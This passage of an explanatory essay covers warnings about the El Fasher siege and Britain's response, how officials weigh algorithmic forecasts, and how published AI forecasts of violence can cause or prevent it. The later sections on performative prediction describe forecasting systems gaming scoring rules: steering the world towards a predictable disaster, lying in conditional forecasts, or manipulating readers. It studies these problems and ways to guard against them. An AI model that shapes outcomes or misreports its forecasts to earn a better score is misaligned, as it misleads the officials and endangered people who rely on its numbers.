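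Her argument about influence deserves some weight. A state that sells drones to the RSF could stop talking to Britain. Raymond replies that pressure had worked before. In June 2024 Britain led the Security Council to pass a resolution demanding an end to the siege. He says that satellite images then showed RSF vehicles stopping, and that a confidential source told the lab the UAE had ordered the pause. Tens of thousands of people escaped. The attack resumed when it became clear that nobody would enforce the resolution. Outsiders can't check the source, and the RSF may have had other reasons to stop, but if Raymond is right, even a weak response saved many lives.

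In January 2025 the United States formally declared that the RSF had committed genocide, and imposed sanctions on the group's leader and seven of its companies in the UAE. El Fasher still fell nine months later, so naming the crime was not enough to protect the city. Sanctions on Emirati officials might have had more effect.

Two days after the city fell, Chapman said that prevention seemed beyond the international community's ability (International Development Committee, *The situation in Sudan*, 2025). At the same hearing, Kate Foster, the Foreign Office's Africa director, accepted that her team was not doing enough to protect civilians. She said the team had enough staff and money to develop options but could not get some of them through the Security Council. In December the government accepted the watchdog's recommendations in full (UK government, *Independent Commission for Aid Impact's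 review of UK aid to Sudan*, 2025).

Britain has since done more. In February 2026, it and four other European countries responded to a UN finding that the violence in El Fasher bore "the hallmarks of genocide" by announcing a coalition to prevent further atrocities in Sudan (UK government, *UN Fact Finding Mission report on El Fasher*). In a follow-up in July, ICAI found that high-level attention had visibly increased and that the Foreign Office was pursuing more of the options from its 2024 paper.

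El Obeid, another besieged city, is the first test of these changes. Will Hines, the Foreign Office's humanitarian director, told MPs in June that early warnings about the city had led to specific instructions to British embassies, and called this "clearly a better model". Asked whether the department had reviewed its response to El Fasher, he said only that it had done things differently since. A written answer from November, in UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026), lists a UN debate on the siege, a UN inquiry, joint statements, and more support for local aid groups, but nothing that puts direct pressure on the RSF's suppliers. In September, a bishop asked what Britain had said to the UAE about reports that paramilitary troops had passed through its bases. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026), mentions regular conversations with the UAE, sanctions on people who supply mercenaries, and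 a general objection to all outside support, but not what Britain said about the reports.

### Which causes AI could change

AI could help most with overload, the problem that Wohlstetter described. A language model can read every intercepted message and local news report, and it can compare a request for information about Pearl Harbor with similar requests about other ports. But if it reads 100 times as many reports as human analysts, with the same false-alarm rate, it will produce 100 times as many false alarms. Overload was not the problem in El Fasher, where one lab sent repeated reports about one city.

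**False alarms.** Officials can lose faith in a good forecaster through bad luck. Suppose an official thinks that a new forecaster is equally likely to be good, with a precision of 30 percent, or poor, with a precision of 5 percent. The chance of five false alarms in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, for a good forecaster and 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, for a poor one. After five false alarms, the official should put the probability that the forecaster is good at

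0.17 / (0.17 + 0.77) = 18 percent,

down from 50. An AI system can reduce this problem because it can make thousands of forecasts about many countries, so officials can judge it on far more than five alarms. A human expert on Darfur can't build up a record that quickly.

**Distrust of the source.** Ferguson told MPs that officials sometimes treated outside experts as opponents. A ministry would find it harder to dismiss a statistical model as a campaigner, especially one that gives low probabilities for most countries. But the model may depend on the same sources, and an official who distrusts a charity's reports of burned villages has no more reason to believe a forecast built on them. A language model's learned associations with particular countries can also affect its estimates, as Yang found with the invasion that had three names.

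**The cost of acting.** A forecast doesn't make it cheaper or safer to send peacekeepers, but it can help officials compare options, for example by estimating how far the risk would fall if the Security Council imposed an arms embargo. Such estimates are much less certain than a forecast of whether violence will happen, because governments have tried each option only a few times. Arab News reported that the Foreign Office had several options in 2024 and chose between them partly on cost. If that is right, such estimates could still have been useful.

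AI helps least when officials ignore warnings out of loyalty to an ally. If Raymond's account is correct, British officials already believed the warnings, so a more accurate forecast would not have changed their minds. It might even have given them more reason to suppress it, because ignoring it would have been more embarrassing. Raymond thought public anger could have changed the government's position. He recalled that students, celebrities and religious leaders had marched for Darfur 20 years earlier, and said there was no such demand now.

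### How officials respond to a machine's number

Experiments suggest that experienced officials may give algorithms too little weight. *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that ordinary people often trusted advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Both findings are a problem for conflict forecasts, because even a good system will raise many false alarms.

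People can also trust AI too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with no experience of AI tended to be slightly wary of it, while those with a little tended to rely on it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. A ministry may therefore be most likely to rely on chatbots too much when it has just started using them.

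Putting probabilities in numbers can make officials more cautious, whoever produces them. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals scenarios that described the chances of success either in numbers or in words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for further information. This caution could prevent an overreaction, such as boarding the wrong ship. It could also widen the warning-response gap, because sending peacekeepers is risky, and Ferguson complained that officials facing a crisis always ask for more evidence.

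A bare number may also be easy to set aside. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), which draws on interviews and earlier writing on warning, found that a warning has to persuade decision-makers and lead them to a definite decision, and that people who warn should think more about what is possible than about what is most likely. An official may be reassured by a forecast of 8 percent, even if the government should act at a much lower probability. A forecaster can help by adding the usual risk for such a country, the evidence that raised the estimate above it, and the decision the forecast should lead to. Raymond's draft cable did much of this, but its effect is unknown.

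None of these experiments tested officials who had to decide whether to act on an AI forecast of a massacre, and even the VIEWS team rarely learns how governments use its forecasts.

### Public forecasts and pressure on forecasters

A ministry cannot edit a forecast that has already been published. If a system had published a high risk of mass killing in Darfur in 2023, removing "genocide" from an internal assessment would have achieved less, because MPs and journalists could have asked why the two differed. Ministers would also have found it harder to say later that nobody had told them. But publication cannot make a government act on a warning. Most of the lab's reports on El Fasher were public, as were the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the attack on the Moscow concert hall.

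Governments can also pressure the forecaster. In December 2024 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network warned that famine was likely in northern Gaza. The American ambassador to Israel publicly criticised the report for using outdated population figures, and the network withdrew it after American officials asked it to. The objection may have been fair, but the episode shows that a funder can get a public forecast withdrawn within days.

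Raymond's lab gave up US State Department funding in January 2024 so that it could warn independently, and relied on private donors instead. But private donors can also apply pressure. Matthew Smith, who runs the human rights group Fortify Rights, told MPs that two charities had stopped funding the group because of its criticism of China. An AI company that sells to governments has more to lose than a small lab, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows. It could also give in to pressure less visibly, by training a model to be vaguer about certain countries.

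Several independent forecasters are harder to silence than one. If three systems estimate the risk in Sudan and one estimate suddenly falls sharply without any change in the news, outsiders can ask why. Ministries could also protect their analysts' work by storing a cryptographic hash of each draft with an outside auditor. If someone later removed a word, the analysts could prove it.

A rule that forces someone to reply would address the gap more directly. Ferguson wants ministers to have a duty to consider serious warnings about atrocities. When the committee's chair suggested something similar, Chapman said it could be good if used judiciously. Raymond told MPs that "passion is no substitute for protocol" and pointed to US reforms after Rwanda, which include a channel for dissenting diplomats and a law on preventing genocide. Those reforms did not save El Fasher either, but they did make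 one official, the secretary of state, responsible for declaring an atrocity.

AI forecasts would make such a duty easier to apply, because a published probability can be checked against a threshold. Whenever a forecast passed it, a minister would have to state in writing, within a week or two, what the government would do and why, even if the decision was to do nothing. At Mueller and Rauh's lower cutoff, which flagged about 25 countries a month, ministers would write about 300 replies a year, or fewer if they only had to reply again when the risk had risen.

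## Whether a forecast can cause or prevent the violence it describes

A minister who acts on a forecast of a massacre may prevent it, and an officer who reads that a coup will succeed may join it. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, gave the classic example of a prediction changing what it predicts. He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. Anyone who believed the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that it was true.

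Merton also applied the idea to war. In his example, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable, and each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stockpiles grow, and eventually the expectation of war helps cause it.

Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that were false at the start. That condition is hard to apply to probabilities, which are rarely plainly false. Here, a forecast is self-fulfilling if releasing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if releasing it makes the event less likely.

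### Forecasts that include their own effect

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of machine learning models whose predictions influence what they predict. In their example, a bank thinks that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply the theory to single probabilities. If publishing the forecast *q* makes the true probability *f*(*q*), the forecast is accurate only when

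*q* = *f*(*q*).

A number that satisfies this equation is a fixed point.

Take a country where the risk of a coup is 5 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and where each point in a published forecast adds 0.6 points to the risk:

*f*(*q*) = 0.05 + 0.6*q*.

If the forecaster publishes 5 percent, the true risk becomes 8 percent. If the forecaster corrects the number to 8, the risk becomes 9.8. The corrections get smaller, and the forecast settles at 12.5 percent. It is then accurate, but the coup is two and a half times as likely as it would have been without the forecast.

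Now take a town where the risk of an attack is 40 percent without a forecast, and where the government sends more guards when the forecast is higher:

*f*(*q*) = 0.4 − 0.5*q*

Suppose the risk of an attack is 40 percent if no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that risk by half a point, until it reaches zero at a forecast of 80 percent. Publishing a forecast of 40 percent cuts the risk to 20 percent, but correcting the forecast to 20 percent raises the risk to 30. With repeated corrections, the forecast settles at about 27 percent, where it matches the risk. In this case, an accurate public forecast prevents a third of the attacks that would otherwise happen.

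Perdomo and colleagues prove that a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced settles in a similar way, provided the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the town, the corrections would grow instead of shrinking if each extra point in the forecast cut the risk by more than one point.

Publishing an accurate forecast may also be impossible. Suppose the UN sends peacekeepers to a town if and only if the forecast risk of an attack is above 50 percent, and that an attack is certain without them and impossible with them. A forecast of 50 percent or less leads to an attack, and a higher one prevents it, so no forecast can match the actual risk. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a version of this problem in which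 a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing that prevents them.

### When several forecasts would be accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability is

*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9),

which gives these results:

| Published forecast | True probability after publication |
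|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% |

The AI's forecast would be accurate if it published 10, 60 or 90 percent. The 60 percent forecast is unstable, because repeated corrections would move a slightly higher forecast to 90 and a slightly lower one to 10. The AI cannot use the bank's accounts to choose between 10 and 90, since both would be accurate, so in effect it decides whether the bank will probably survive.

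A forecaster may make this choice without meaning to. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that judging oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) on accuracy rewards them for making the world more predictable. An accurate forecast *q* has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), and lower scores are better. If the two stable answers were 10 and 95 percent, their expected scores would be about 0.09 and 0.05, so a system trained to get the best score would answer 95 percent, even though that answer makes the violence more likely.

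*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to reduce forecasting error, learning and steering. A forecaster can learn more about the world, or steer the world towards the forecast. People who ask about future violence want the forecast to steer the world away from what it predicts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that people who ask an oracle to identify risks want prophecies that prove themselves wrong.

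The more people respond to a forecast, the more it can change events. A research website that a few hundred officials consult probably changes the risk of violence very little, while a chatbot that gives millions of people the same answer could change it more.

### Belief in a coup's success

Of all forms of political violence, coups most resemble bank runs. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that soldiers choosing a side mainly want to avoid a civil war. A soldier who dislikes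 the plotters may therefore still join them if everyone else seems to be doing so.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. Singh therefore thinks that plotters who seize a radio station should announce that they have already won rather than justify the coup, because the announcement may come true even if it is a lie.

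Governments can use the same method. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's supporters spread the belief that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup.

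A credible forecast could have the same effect as a broadcast. The plotters in an earlier example would act only if their chance of success was above 75 percent. If the bank-run formula also described coups, they would act after seeing a published forecast of 90 percent, which would then prove accurate, but would not act after seeing one of 10 percent.

Orbach objects that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and that Singh's theory gives too little weight to ideology. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think that the rebels would win, but the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt, and nobody with influence could support it any longer. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and announced their victory, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks.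 Orbach concludes that one broadcast can rarely decide a coup's outcome in a country with many sources of news. A forecast on a single website would presumably have even less effect.

A chatbot could have more influence in the first hours of a coup, because soldiers on both sides could ask it who was winning. It might also treat the plotters' announcements as evidence. Lee and colleagues warn that people could bias AI forecasts by publishing misleading material for the systems to find. If plotters filled the web with claims of victory, a chatbot could give them a 90 percent chance of success in a forecast that looked neutral. While a coup is under way, a chatbot should therefore report what independent witnesses have confirmed and not estimate the coup's chance of success.

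### Fear of being attacked first

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes "reactive conflict", in which one side believes the other is aggressive and attacks it. The other side fights back, which seems to confirm the belief.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if its enemy struck first, 80 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck. If it puts the chance of an enemy attack at *q*, it expects to lose 100*q* by waiting, so striking first looks better when *q* is above 80 percent. A published forecast of 70 percent could still push either side to attack, because each government knows that the other has read it and may suspect that the other would strike at 60 percent. That suspicion raises its own estimate of the chance of an attack, perhaps past 80 percent. Publishing a forecast that one rival will probably attack therefore gives both a reason to strike first, even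 though publishing who would win a war can help them reach a deal, as in the earlier bargaining example.

The best-known attempt to forecast a first strike is Operation RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), which the KGB, the Soviet security service, launched in 1981. KGB officers abroad looked for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in ministries or unusual blood donation drives. By late 1984 the KGB had a list of 292 such signs. It also used a computer model with about 40,000 weighted factors to compare Soviet and American power. According to a 1990 American review, the model put the Soviet Union at 45 in 1984, on a scale where the United States scored 100.

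The system reinforced the fear that had led to its creation. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that his colleagues sent Moscow the alarming signs it had asked for, even though they did not believe them. Officials there could then treat the reports as evidence that the fear was justified.

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, which rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had seen no real danger of imminent war, but a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". Historians also disagree about the danger. Simon Miles argues that there was no war scare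 in Moscow during the exercise and that RYaN, the Soviet programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, was still incomplete. Nate Jones, who has published many of the declassified documents, thinks the danger was real.

RYaN is therefore good evidence that an organisation can fill a warning system with false alarms, but weak evidence that such a system nearly caused a nuclear war. RYaN was also secret, so outsiders could not see its list of indicators and explain why the lights were on in government offices. AI systems can make similar mistakes much faster, as when a chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. United Nations University's *Governing Invisible* calls such feedback "endogenous risk loops" and gives the example of a defence model that escalates perceived threats.

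### Flight of people and money

A forecast of war can frighten investors and families into leaving the country, as Ukraine's president feared before the Russian invasion. The forecast is self-fulfilling only if their departure makes violence more likely.

A published forecast might raise the risk of conflict by slowing economic growth. In 2004 Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall to study the effect of economic shocks on civil conflict in 41 African countries. They estimated that a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict in the following year by about half. Antonio Ciccone later disputed their reading of the rainfall data. Even if the estimate is right, the effect of a forecast would probably be small. If a forecast reduced a country's growth by one percentage point, and the effect was proportional, a 5 percent risk of conflict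 would rise to about 5.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent in the coup example.

If a forecast leads most residents to leave a town before an attack, fewer of them die than it predicted. But a half-empty town may be easier to capture, so a forecast that the town will fall could help bring that about.

### Bets on violence

In July 2003 two US senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, publicized a plan by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, for a Policy Analysis Market. Traders would have bet on political and military events in the Middle East, and officials would have used the prices as forecasts. The project's website gave the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of a bet. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day.

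Critics feared that terrorists could bet on an attack and then carry it out. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked on the project, has said that its stakes would have been a few tens of dollars, too little to pay for an assassination. A $50 bet on contracts that cost 5 cents and pay $1 if an attack happens would bring a profit of $950. The worry is more serious in larger markets, where a $100,000 bet at the same price would bring $1.9 million if enough people were willing to sell.

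People have used violence to make money from financial bets. In 2017 a man bombed the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club, after buying options that would pay out if the club's shares fell. His motive was profit, not politics, but someone could profit from an attack on a president in the same way.

Bets by people who already know about an attack may be a more common problem. In January 2026 a new account on Polymarket made about $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president would lose power, shortly before American forces captured him. If the bettor knew of the operation, the bets could have raised the price and warned the target.

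American law allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, to block contracts on war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2011 the commission adopted a regulation that barred exchanges from listing any such contracts. It began to rewrite its rules for prediction markets in 2026. American rules have limited reach because sites outside the country also offer bets on wars.

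If people can bet on an event that an AI forecasts, someone could profit by causing it, and this danger grows with the size of the stakes. The forecast alone pays nobody. Someone who has bet against a war can also gain by preventing it, but it is usually much easier for one person to start violence than to stop it.

### When a warning works

A warning that people act on may look wrong afterwards. In early February 2022, American officials said that Russia was planning a fake film of a Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as a pretext for invasion. If no such film appeared, the public could not tell whether the announcement had stopped it or the officials had been mistaken.

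This affects how people score forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 towns a 40 percent risk of attack each, and is right about what would happen if nobody acted. Governments then send guards, which halves the risk, so 20 towns suffer attacks instead of 40. The forecaster now seems badly calibrated. The expected Brier score is

(0.4 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20.

A rival who privately forecast 20 percent for each town would score 0.16 and look like the better forecaster, despite having helped nobody.

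Trust falls in the same way. In an earlier example, five false alarms in a row cut an official's confidence that a forecaster was good from 50 to 18 percent. That calculation assumed that nobody prevented anything. If responses stop half of the violence that would otherwise follow an alarm, a good forecaster's precision falls from 30 to 15 percent and a poor one's from 5 to 2.5 percent. After five quiet alarms, the official's confidence should then be

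0.85⁵ / (0.85⁵ + 0.975⁵) = 33 percent.

The official who calls all five false alarms will trust the forecaster too little.

AI systems can make this mistake too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which people act on a model's predictions, their actions change the data, and developers retrain the model on it. If troop movements led to violence 40 percent of the time before governments used the model, and 20 percent afterwards, the retrained model would predict a lower risk from troop movements. Governments might then stop responding to them, and the rate would return to 40 percent. To avoid this, developers need to record what people did after each forecast.

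The size of these distortions depends on how people use forecasts. Hegre and colleagues think it is more realistic for conflict forecasts to help people limit the consequences of violence than to help them prevent it. Sending food to a town in advance, for example, doesn't change whether an attack happens, so it would not make a forecast of the attack look wrong.

### Forecasting what happens if people act

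A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by giving separate probabilities for different responses. In the example where the UN sends peacekeepers only if the forecast is above 50 percent, no single number could be right, but a forecast of "100 percent without peacekeepers, 0 percent with them" is correct whatever the UN does. Separate probabilities are also more useful to a minister, because they show how much a response would help.

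According to Boeken and colleagues, this works only if the conditions in the forecast cover every way in which publishing it could affect the outcome. The example assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the UN's decision. If rebels read it too and attack before the peacekeepers arrive, both probabilities may be wrong. A complete forecast would also need conditions for how rebels, banks, neighbouring states and families respond.

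Past data can also mislead forecasters. The UN sends peacekeepers to dangerous places, so countries with peacekeepers may have more violence than countries without them, even if every mission reduces it. Simply comparing the two groups would make peacekeepers appear to cause attacks. The forecaster has to estimate how violence in the same country would differ with and without peacekeepers.

Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new opportunity to lie, because only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked. Suppose an attack is 95 percent likely if a minister does nothing and 50 percent likely if the minister sends mediators. An honest forecaster leads the minister to send mediators and expects a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who falsely claims that mediators would raise the risk to 99 percent leads the minister to do nothing and expects a score of 0.95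 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

Boeken and colleagues examine a solution that rewards the forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for how well things turn out for the person making the decision. The forecaster would then gain from preventing an attack, but only if the reward for peace outweighed the better accuracy score that comes from a predictable disaster.

### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

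Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, an AI system that answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. Their concern was a very powerful AI that might use its answers to manipulate people, but the design also applies to forecasts of violence:

1. The system makes a forecast.
2. With a small probability, a mechanism hides the forecast from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
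3. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast.
4. In all other cases, the system gets no score and people read the forecast.

The system can earn a good score only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to influence readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted profit. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, a prediction of 6 was correct if it stayed hidden, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

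In the coup example, such a system would publish 5 percent, and the true risk would rise to 8 percent. In the town example, it would publish 40 percent, and the true risk would fall to 20 percent. A government deciding whether to send guards needs the 40 percent figure, because that is the risk without them, while a family deciding whether to leave needs the 20 percent figure. A forecaster who knew how people respond could publish both numbers and explain each clearly.

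The design would be hard to use for rare violence. A system that forecast coups in 50 countries every month and hid one forecast in 100 would hide six a year. If each country's monthly risk of a coup were 0.2 percent, a coup would follow a hidden forecast about once in 80 years, so the system would learn almost nothing about coups from its scores. Hiding more forecasts would mean withholding warnings from more people.

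A further problem is that people can consult other forecasters. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after one oracle's answer is erased, nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might predict the world in which people read the second one's answer. If VIEWS hid its forecast for Sudan, people could still look at conflictforecast.org or ask a chatbot.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider a simpler oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers, and whose answers people always see. They advise against asking it about events that its predictions could make likely. Whether a coup will succeed seems a clear example.

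### Scoring rules that reward accuracy

Ordinary scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In the coup example, the accurate forecast of 12.5 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.11. A forecaster can expect a better score, 0.05, by understating the risk and publishing 0 percent, even while knowing that the true risk will then be 5 percent. In the town example, the forecaster gets the best expected score by overstating the risk, publishing 32.5 percent when doing so makes the true risk about 24 percent.

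Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can affect the outcome, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never accurate, apart from forecasts of 0 or 100 percent. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether there will be a coup, they find scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome.

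These rules would be hard to use. The reward for accuracy has to vary enormously between probabilities, so a human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for being accurate near 67 percent and a few cents near 50 percent. If more than one forecast would be accurate, the rules still favour either the highest or the lowest. For questions with three or more outcomes, such as peace, a failed coup or a successful one, no scoring rule can guarantee forecasts that are arbitrarily close to accurate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that ordinary rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no questions with audits.

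Changing how the system learns may be more practical. Developers can treat the outcome as fixed while they adjust the forecast, then observe how people respond and adjust again. The corrections from 5 to 8 to 9.8 percent in the coup example worked this way. They lead to an accurate forecast without rewarding the system for choosing an easy outcome. However, the final forecast can still depend on the starting one. In the bank-run example, corrections that start at 30 percent lead to 10 percent, and those that start at 70 percent lead to 90 percent. Someone would have to choose the starting forecast, and people who want to prevent violence would choose a low one if predicting the event makes it more likely.

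### How much direct evidence there is

No study appears to have shown that a published conflict forecast made any war, coup or massacre more or less likely. The evidence on how a forecast might cause or prevent violence comes from rumours, radio broadcasts, secret intelligence and financial bets. One of the clearest cases of prevention is the American warning that helped to stop a bombing in St Petersburg in 2017, but that was a private threat assessment about a specific plot. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling AI forecasts as a risk that needs more research, but their example is a forecast of recession.

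The lack of evidence doesn't show that forecasts have no effect. Biggs explains that self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to prove because a researcher has to show that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Psychologists have done this by telling teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual promise, then comparing those pupils' later results with their classmates'. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for a war, because they can't repeat it with a different forecast.

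Researchers could test whether publishing a forecast changes the risk of violence by randomly choosing which forecasts to publish and which to keep secret. They would need about 440 forecasts, half of them public, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in risk from 5 to 12.5 percent, and more than 16,000 for the same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 6 percent. They would need even more if neighbouring countries reacted to each other's forecasts or if many forecasts covered the same conflict. The experiment would also withhold information from people in danger. A fairer version would publish every forecast but randomly delay some by a week or two, though this could detect only effects that appear quickly.
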